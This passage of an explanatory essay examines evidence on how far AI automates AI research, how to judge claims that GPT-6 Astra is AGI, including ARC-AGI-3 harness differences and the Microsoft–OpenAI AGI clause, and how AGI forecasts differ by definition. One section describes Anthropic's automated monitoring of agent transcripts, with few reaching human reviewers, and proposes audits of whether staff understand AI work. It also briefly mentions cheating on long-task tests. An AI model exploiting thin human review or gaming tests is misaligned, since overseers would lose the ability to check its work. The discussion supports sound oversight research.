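METR then made its own assessment, working inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with internal data, test scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If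 this means 80 percent of the extra pace, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just under Anthropic's twofold mark. If the overall speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times, the figure would be about 1.2 or 2.6, respectively.

The two assessments also use different baselines. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compares it with an earlier period in which researchers already used some AI. METR's figure could be higher if it used a baseline without AI. Nobody can say with much confidence whether AI has doubled the pace, because the estimate is so close to two and its range is so wide.

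Trends in test scores don't settle how much AI research is automated either. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes how Anthropic looked for a change in how quickly its own models' scores on the index were rising. The scores rose 1.86 times as fast as before if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. The second figure depends heavily on the jump to Mythos Preview, and one unusually good model can look like a new trend until a few more have come out.

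Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At the time, Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code. Anyone who judged how much research was automated from the pace of progress alone would have concluded that AI was already doing a great deal of it.

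Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a more demanding test. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power from outside the loop, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1.

In this formula, *a* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability) divided by the growth rate of research effort. *b* is how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and *c* is how strongly AI improves when algorithms become more efficient. If the product of *a*, *b* and *c* is below one, each cycle adds less than the one before, and growth slows.

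Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is met if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents launched. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to research that is 2.4 times as productive, but self-sustaining acceleration would require about 4 times. They conclude that it has probably not begun, although the gain per point has been rising and could reach 15 percent in the near future.

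The inputs to this calculation are weak. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, counting every stage of training, include 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. If research effort triples every year, *a* is about 1.1 with the lower estimate and 2.1 with the higher one. No public data shows how much companies spend running AI to do research. The 9 percent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so the calculation has the same weaknesses as the companies' own figures, even though outside economists did it.

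Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the work until another part limits progress. Suppose the sort of code that Claude made 52 times faster accounts for half the cost of a training run. That speed-up cuts the run's total cost by only about half, and further speed-ups to the same code save almost nothing.

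Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't yet raised research productivity enough to reach the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They worry more about what happens after full automation. They cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the return to research, which corresponds to *a*. Once AI does all the research, a return above one is enough for acceleration, because more efficient AI means a proportionally larger workforce. If the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, its pace would increase tenfold within about 18 months.

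### Three answers from the same few months

The table applies seven possible end points to these results, most of which date from May to October 2026.

| End point | Evidence | Has AI reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI at least collaborates on most research work | Over 90% at Anthropic, rated by its own models | Reached |
| AI leads most research work | 26% at Anthropic, rated by its own models | Not reached |
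| AI can do an intern's research tasks under direction | OpenAI's own measurements | Reached |
| AI does research without people | No measured area at Anthropic is fully autonomous | Not reached |
| AI completes a 40-hour task half the time | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | Cannot be measured |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Anthropic finds that it hasn't; METR's range implies about 1.2 to 2.6 times | Cannot be measured precisely enough |
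| AI progress accelerates without outside inputs | About 9% per capability point, where 15% is needed | Probably not reached |

A company can cite the first or third row to claim that AI research is automated, and a critic can cite the second or fourth to dispute it, both using accurate numbers. The last two rows matter most for an intelligence explosion, but they are based on the weakest data.

Both "reached" entries rely on a company's assessment of itself, which is hard to avoid while only the companies hold the records. This can cause problems even if the companies are honest, because they choose which figures to collect and publish. They tend to choose figures their computers already log, such as lines of code and hours of running time, and these don't show whether a discarded idea deserved another week of work.

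### What a better test would need

A company could measure the effect of AI on research directly by running an experiment. It could plan 40 comparable projects, give half of the teams its newest model and the other half last year's model, and have outside researchers judge the results without knowing which team produced them. Every team would still have AI, since few companies would agree to give it up altogether. The experiment would measure the gain from one year's improvement, after accounting for the time people spend correcting agents, and wouldn't rely on anyone remembering how slow work used to be. The company would lose some speed on half of the projects, and the results might still take months to judge.

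The same approach could test whether AI can choose a research question. Experienced researchers could rank proposals from people and AI systems without knowing who wrote which. The company would then have to carry out a random selection of the proposals, including some ranked low, because otherwise the test would measure only whether AI can imitate the researchers' taste. Tests of long tasks need new problems and a rule for scoring cheating that is published before the first model takes the test.

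Outsiders also need data that companies don't routinely publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces, and for a breakdown of research spending into staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reporting compulsory. In the meantime, Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access comparable to its employees', Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. An evaluator with this access could rate the same work that Claude rates and check whether the ratings match.

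None of these tests would show whether the people who approve AI's work understand it. People can be formally in charge of that work but review little of it. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of strain in open-source AI projects, where human reviewers' comments per line of AI-assisted code fell by June 2026 to 36 percent of the early 2024 rate for all code. But regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code by then. The rate would have fallen by about that much even if reviewers had written as many comments as before, so the drop may only reflect the larger amount of code.

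Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test understanding directly. Auditors call the people responsible for a piece of work to a meeting of about 90 minutes at short notice. For each important part, at least one of them must be able to explain how the design works, what the code does and why the team made its main decisions. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. If they fail, the company has to hold back any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem.

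The number of audits depends on how common failures are. If a fraction *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits catch at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If the failure rate is 10 percent, 22 audits have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of about that size, with two full-time auditors for three months and about 150 hours of the company's time. That is a small commitment for a company that runs 30,000 agents at once, but the pilot can't measure the failure rate precisely. If two of the 22 audits failed, the true rate could be from about 1 to 29 percent.

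No company has tried the audits yet, and the grading rules are untested. If everyone passed a pilot, the result would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the questions were too easy. Failures would be more informative. If the staff responsible for a task that AI "leads" couldn't explain what they had approved, the task would be closer to "autonomous" than its rating suggests.

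## Judging and certifying a claim that AGI has arrived

Anyone who hears that AGI has arrived can judge the claim by asking five questions.

1. Which definition of AGI does the claim rely on?
2. Which test shows that the system meets the definition?
3. Under what conditions did the system take the test?
4. Who checked the result, and what do they gain from it?
5. What does the definition require that the test leaves out?

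The definition comes first because without one nobody can tell which test matters or what score would be enough, so the claim can't be checked even if it is true. GPT-6 Astra is a good case to try the questions on because OpenAI's president and the head of its preferred chip supplier both linked the model to AGI in September 2026, and an independent organisation had tested it.

### What Huang and Brockman said

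Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, made two claims about AGI in 2026, and the earlier one is easier to judge. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested that an AI would count as AGI if it could start and run a company worth more than $1 billion. According to Gulf News' *‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’*, Huang thought AI had already reached that point, because Fridman had specified $1 billion but "didn't say forever". R&D World quotes Huang describing an agent that makes a hugely popular app which then "kind of dies away". He gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building a company like Nvidia.

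Fridman's definition includes a figure, so somebody could test it, but Huang didn't name a company that an AI had started and run. His evidence was OpenClaw, an open-source platform on which AI agents work together to build software. The definition is also a strange test of human-level AI, since hardly any human could pass it. Because a company is worth whatever investors will pay, an AI could pass during a boom and fail with the same app a year later.

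On 6 September, three days after Astra's launch, Huang declared on X that AGI had arrived and credited Astra. This time he offered no definition. In the same post he promised 400,000 more GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, since Nvidia sells the chips. That is a good reason for someone else to check the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

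Brockman's position is less clear. Fried reports that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but answered "I think it might be about this model" when reporters asked about Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and expected that the previous model, Astra or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This prediction is about people's opinions, so a survey would test it better than a benchmark would.

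He came closer to a definition earlier in the year, when he described himself as "70 to 80% there". R&D World reports that he expected AGI within a couple of years, meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. If he still meant this in September, Astra's 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 counts against his claim unless people fail about as many of the tasks, because Astra failed more than a quarter of them.

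In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026), the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. To fill that gap, it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950. The comparison can't settle whether Astra is AGI, because researchers have never agreed on a test and Astra has no results for some of those proposed. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't account for, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Where Astra does have results, the conclusion depends heavily on which test is used. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of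 work done at a computer's command line.

The Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The proof is therefore not evidence that Astra is AGI. It could support a claim that OpenAI has AGI, but only under a definition that allows several systems to share the work, as Karnofsky's definition of automated science does.

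### Two scores for one model

The ARC-AGI-3 result is stronger evidence than either executive's word, because it comes with a definition and an outside tester. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the test follows from this definition. An agent has to explore an unfamiliar game, learn how it works, infer the goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize counts the moves to measure how efficiently the agent learns. About 500 members of the public played the games for comparison. The human standard for each level is the median number of moves among the players who finished it, so players who gave up are not counted.

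Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent came from different harnesses. The standard harness erases the model's reasoning between moves but keeps any notes the model writes. The other, called the adapter, keeps the reasoning and condenses long conversations. The tester can also set the model's reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
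| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects Astra's score with the adapter but affects it a lot with the standard harness, although no setting there gets Astra close to 90 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. So the gap seems to come mostly from what Astra can keep between moves, rather than from how much it reasons about each one.

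OpenAI had already complained about this in July 2026. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses, but readers still have to compare scores from the same one. After Astra's launch, many people, including The Next Web by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9 percent on the other harness with Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard one. Even on the standard harness, Astra is far ahead of earlier models. It scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8 percent, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows that two slightly older models scored under 1 percent.

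A certifier would have to decide whether the claim covers the model alone or also the software that manages its memory. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, where the model must decide for itself what to write down. But a firm that uses Astra for its accounts will probably use the memory software too, so the higher score, achieved with that software, better reflects what the firm is buying.

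Counting the software as part of the system makes sense only if the software is general. Strands Agents, which develops software for AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with its harness, compared with 30.16 percent on the official leaderboard. If the developer's figure is right, a weaker model can match Astra with suitable software, and some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote that software. To find out how much, a tester could run the unchanged harness on tasks its developers had never seen. A harness that helped only with these games would be more like a hint than a part of the system. This objection is weaker for OpenAI's adapter, which relies on features the company designed for managing long conversations in general.

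"As efficiently as a human" can also mean several things. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96 percent of levels. It was probably much less efficient with money. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9 percent run cost nearly $19,000, enough to pay for almost 1,500 attempts. ARC Prize also starts counting only when the game starts, which leaves out training. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the AI researcher Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet first. If the count included everything Astra read in training, Astra would be a slower learner than any human.

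### What a perfect score leaves out

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but is "not claiming that it is AGI". When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, it said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Under its definition, AGI must be able to learn *any* skill a human can, but the benchmark covers only games with fixed rules and definite goals, where the same move in the same position always has the same result. A nurse or a negotiator, by contrast, has to learn from people who react differently each time and may not know what they want.

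ARC-AGI-3 is better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it, because one clear failure refutes a claim about every skill, but even a thousand successes can't prove it. If the standard harness is the right one to use, Astra's score of 62.7 percent means it isn't AGI under ARC Prize's definition, because people can solve all of the games. If the adapter is the right one, the result doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI.

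People who agree about what Astra can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate, so he considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI before companies did, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. A higher score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas doesn't require a high score and Goertzel is looking for something the benchmark doesn't measure.

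### Moving the goalposts

Sceptics have downgraded one test after another once machines passed it, and their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that people redraw the boundary of real intelligence whenever a machine crosses it, and dismiss the skill in question as mechanical, so that humans remain special. For example, people treated chess as a test of thinking itself until IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then they began to give it much less weight.

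But people may downgrade a test because they have learned something about it. Many had assumed that a machine would need a broadly capable mind to play chess well. Deep Blue disproved this by playing better than any human while being unable to do anything else. People could still think of intelligence as a broad ability like a person's and stop using chess to detect it. By contrast, someone who had *defined* intelligence as beating the world champion, then added a requirement to write poetry after Kasparov lost, would have been changing the definition itself.

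A critic who calls a test misleading should be able to name something that the definition always required and that the system that passed can't do. This was easy with Deep Blue, which couldn't hold a conversation or read a newspaper. The critic should also try any replacement test on people, because a test that most people fail isn't a test of human-level ability.

Honest corrections to an AGI threshold are easier to recognise when the people behind it follow good procedure. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration, asks whether they fixed the threshold in advance, recorded each change, and applied changes only to later results. ARC Prize does fairly well by this standard. It openly replaced its first benchmark with a harder one and explained why, although Aguilera Briones notes that scores on the two aren't directly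 comparable. It also said that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI, before any model had come close to that score.

The drawback is that no developer can win, because ARC Prize makes new benchmarks as AI advances. The series is meant to measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI. It could reasonably end when nobody can think of a test that ordinary people pass and AI fails, which would be much better evidence of AGI than any single score.

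Marcus faces a version of the same accusation. He said Huang's post of 6 September offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called it an attempted takeover of a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that the post looked more like marketing than measurement, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop the ten-domain definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025 and then shifted the debate to ten tasks from a bet. Several of those tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

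Marcus made the bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in 2024, so he didn't invent the tasks to exclude Astra. But according to the AGI Society, the two men proposed that completing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. A system could complete fewer and still be general, just as a person can be well educated without a doctorate, so failing the bet's test is weak evidence against AGI. Forrester is also right that holding two standards is a problem, because Marcus can point to whichever one AI hasn't met. He could avoid this by saying which one AI would have to meet to change his mind.

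Companies also change the standard for AGI, usually by lowering it. Lowering a standard that AI hasn't met deserves as much suspicion as raising one after AI has met it. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people to keep them apart, and that the leading AI companies have lately been trying to erase it. In 2018, OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Eight years later, the company's president was calling AGI a spiritual concept.

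### When money depended on the answer

For almost seven years, Microsoft had a strong interest in whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI said the money would support building AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the clause that followed, under which only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived. After such a declaration, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to all later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself.

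These terms gave OpenAI leverage, because it could end valuable rights by making a declaration that nobody else had to approve. Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion by 2025 and worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). The reported test, under which AGI had to be able to earn about $100 billion in profits, would have made it harder for OpenAI to use a clever but unprofitable model to get out of the deal. Willison recounts that Microsoft was one of the early investors due a share of those profits.

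The table compares the terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, which introduced the expert panel, with those that replaced them six months later.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | The published terms don't mention AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
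| Exclusivity of those rights | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the October terms, AGI would have ended both Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's future revenue. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share as 20 percent. If OpenAI had earned $40 billion a year in revenue, it would have owed Microsoft $8 billion for each year without a verified declaration.

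Microsoft now had less to lose from a declaration of AGI, because it kept access to models built after AGI and could pursue AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before the declaration, it had to stay within limits on computing power. According to the companies' announcement, these limits were significantly above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

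The announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel or which definition they would use. Because the members would have had to decide without an agreed standard, the choice of members might have determined the result. The panel would have verified AGI at once if its members shared Agüera y Arcas's view, and rejected OpenAI's claim if they shared Bach's.

When OpenAI later announced new investors and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the October terms still applied. In April 2026 they changed the terms. Besides the changes in the table, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would no longer pay it a revenue share. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the new terms as the end of the AGI clause, and Brockman later confirmed this. The companies gave no reason for the change. Aguilera Briones points out that they also didn't say whether the panel still had a role or claim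 that the clause had proved unworkable.

The change made it much less risky for OpenAI to say it had reached AGI. If Brockman had told reporters so under the October terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know exactly what he meant. By September no licence or payment depended on whether the claim was true, so neither company needed to check it. Astra is also far more capable than any model OpenAI had released by April, so the timing doesn't show that Brockman had been waiting for the clause to be removed.

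### Who may declare the result

Aguilera Briones concludes from such cases that certifying AGI is an exercise of institutional authority. Aguilera Briones first points out that the same system can qualify as AGI under one definition and not under another. The example is the claim, common between 2023 and 2025, that AI was already AGI because it beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. Those systems could qualify under a definition based on performance, provided the person making the claim chose the tasks. They didn't meet the ten-domain definition, because they had almost no long-term memory, and they ranked as "emerging" on DeepMind's levels.

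Aguilera Briones argues that more test results can't settle this kind of disagreement, because the definitions count different achievements as AGI. Somebody has to choose between them, and the choice can move investment, trigger regulation and change who owns what. So before relying on any definition, people should find out who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the result, who can check it or hear an appeal, and who may change the rule.

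The opposite view is that a good enough benchmark would settle the matter without any authority. Mathematics offers some support for this, since it hardly matters who announced a proof if independent proof checkers accept it. But whether the proof earns a prize depends on the rules of whoever offers the prize.

ARC-AGI-3 is in a similar position. It can establish how many moves Astra needs, a count no panel of experts could overrule, but not whether learning games quickly is enough for AGI. A broader benchmark would cover more skills, but its designers would have to choose the skills, the pass mark and the harness. Critics could dispute each choice, so someone would need the authority to decide that the choices stand.

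Aguilera Briones may still underestimate how far evidence can settle whether a system is AGI. Nobody needs an authority to rule that a pocket calculator isn't AGI, because it fails every definition. If a future system met every serious definition, including those that require long-term memory and physical skill, an official announcement would add little. Certifiers matter for systems such as Astra, which meet lenient definitions but fail demanding ones. They have less to decide as AI meets more of the demanding definitions.

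The proposed audit is also untested. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them without other assessors, and acknowledges that others might score them differently. The scores are meant for settling public disputes, so a safety team would need different ones.

Choosing a certifier requires more care when more depends on the verdict. Brockman could leave the question to Astra's users because nothing in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on their answer. The parties to a contract can appoint anyone they both trust, and they can rewrite the clause if it stops working, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. A country that adopts a definition from abroad is in a weaker position, because whoever wrote the definition can revise it without asking. Aguilera Briones suggests that such a country should employ people who can examine the definition, dispute it and refuse changes. Employing them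 would cost far less than building the country's own models.

A public verdict would be easier to trust if different bodies did different parts of the work. One could publish the definition before testing began, another could run the tests for a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and a third could hear appeals. The developer would have to provide the model and the computing power, but it wouldn't choose the tests or the harness.

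Governments have not set up anything like this for Astra. Constantin reports that the European Commission can use its powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the market, by which time investors and customers may already have acted on the company's announcement.

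## Comparing forecasts that use different end points

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on the definition of AGI as much as a claim that it has already arrived does. Some of the best evidence on how much the definition can change the forecast date comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences.

### One state of AI, two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some of them forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that somebody could build machines that do each of them better and at lower cost than people.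 Both questions were about when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone did it, and both excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

The forecasts put full automation after high-level machine intelligence, and both this order and the size of the gap are strange. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had a gap of more than sixty years between the two dates.

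Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and automation may seem further off when respondents picture a particular surgeon than when they think about "tasks". Respondents also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and their most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. Some may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds the possibility that respondents didn't think about the questions carefully.

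Forecasts of the same event also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents gave the years by which the chance of the event would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, while the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for high-level machine intelligence had moved to 2042 and the date for automating every occupation to 2098, still 56 years later. Only about 10 percent of the invited researchers replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

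In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) finds that people have quoted the 2023 survey's earlier date far more often than the later one. He merges the two questions into a single forecast, with a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. This makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument. But if respondents had two different events in mind, the merged forecast doesn't give a date for either one.

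### What current forecasts are about

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 human performance, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote instead describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Someone who answered the footnote's version would have had reason to give a later year.

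Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has two questions about AGI. The first, about "weakly general AI", requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The second, about the first "general AI", requires a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try hard to expose the machine, score highly on knowledge and programming tests, and assemble a complicated model car. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, says that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI. The model car is an exception, since a system that can't handle physical objects could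 meet the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria but couldn't assemble the car.

Two individual forecasts are also fairly specific. Cunningham and colleagues quote Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in May 2026 gave a 60 percent chance that a system that "could autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. The table compares these forecasts, with the Metaculus dates taken from the site's list of AGI questions in July 2026.

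| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | A system exists that could build its successor by itself | None | 60% by end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system can pass four tests, and someone announces it | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system can pass harder tests, including the model car, and someone announces it | None | October 2032 |
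| Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None | 50% by 2034 |
| AI Impacts respondents, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisturbed | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 50% by 2050 |
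| AI Impacts respondents, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | None | 50% by 2098 |

Only the two AI Impacts rows are hard to reconcile. Clark's forecast, for example, is compatible with one from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters gave only an 8 to 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. A system could be able to build its successor and still have to wait for chips, so growth might not triple even if Clark is right. The word "could" makes his forecast hard to check, because a company may have such a system and never let it work alone.

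The AI Futures Project's automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. It would come earlier in the same process, so a date for it isn't a date for AGI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. It follows individuals because an average can move when different people take part, even if nobody has changed their mind. A change in participants may explain part of the shift on Metaculus, where the median forecast went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues.

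Some recent statements are too vague to put in the table. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that full automation of AI research within a few years "should be taken seriously", which could mean a 5 percent chance or a 50 percent chance. By November, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic had announced that it may soon meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The announcement gives no date, and Anthropic wrote the definition itself.

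### Putting two forecasts on the same event

Alexander's forecast is useful for comparisons because it covers two end points. He gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50 percent chance that it will actually be doing half of them less than 10 years after it gains that ability. Adding the two medians gives about 2044 for the later event.

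Suppose an economist forecasts "AGI in 2054", 20 years later than Alexander, but by AGI she means AI doing half of all knowledge-work jobs. If she thinks employers will take 15 years to adopt AI once it is good enough to do those jobs, she expects it to be good enough in 2039.

| | Alexander | Economist | Years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI", as each defines it | 2034 | 2054 | 20 |
| AI can do 90% of the jobs | 2034 | 2039 | 5 |
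| Time until AI does half of them | 10 years | 15 years | 5 |
| AI does half of the jobs | 2044 | 2054 | 10 |

If both forecast what AI can do, they are 5 years apart, and if both forecast what it does, they are 10 years apart. The size of the real disagreement depends on the event because they also disagree about how long adoption takes. Alexander points out that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from invaluable for most jobs to being in use at most jobs, which is evidence about adoption but not about when AI will be good enough. (Medians don't strictly add up. Both of Alexander's estimates leave room for very long waits, so his median for the later event is probably somewhat after 2044.)

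Most published forecasts don't come with an estimate of the delay, so nobody can translate them this way without guessing. Conditions are easier to remove. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, there is a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75 percent chance that it happens by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore

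0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

To reach 50 percent overall, the conditional chance has to be 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5 percent. It reaches that level about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the experts' date without the condition is about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shows that converting forecasts to make them comparable can also widen the gap between them. The experts' date was about 18 years later than Metaculus's date for "general AI" before the conversion, and is about 25 years later after it.

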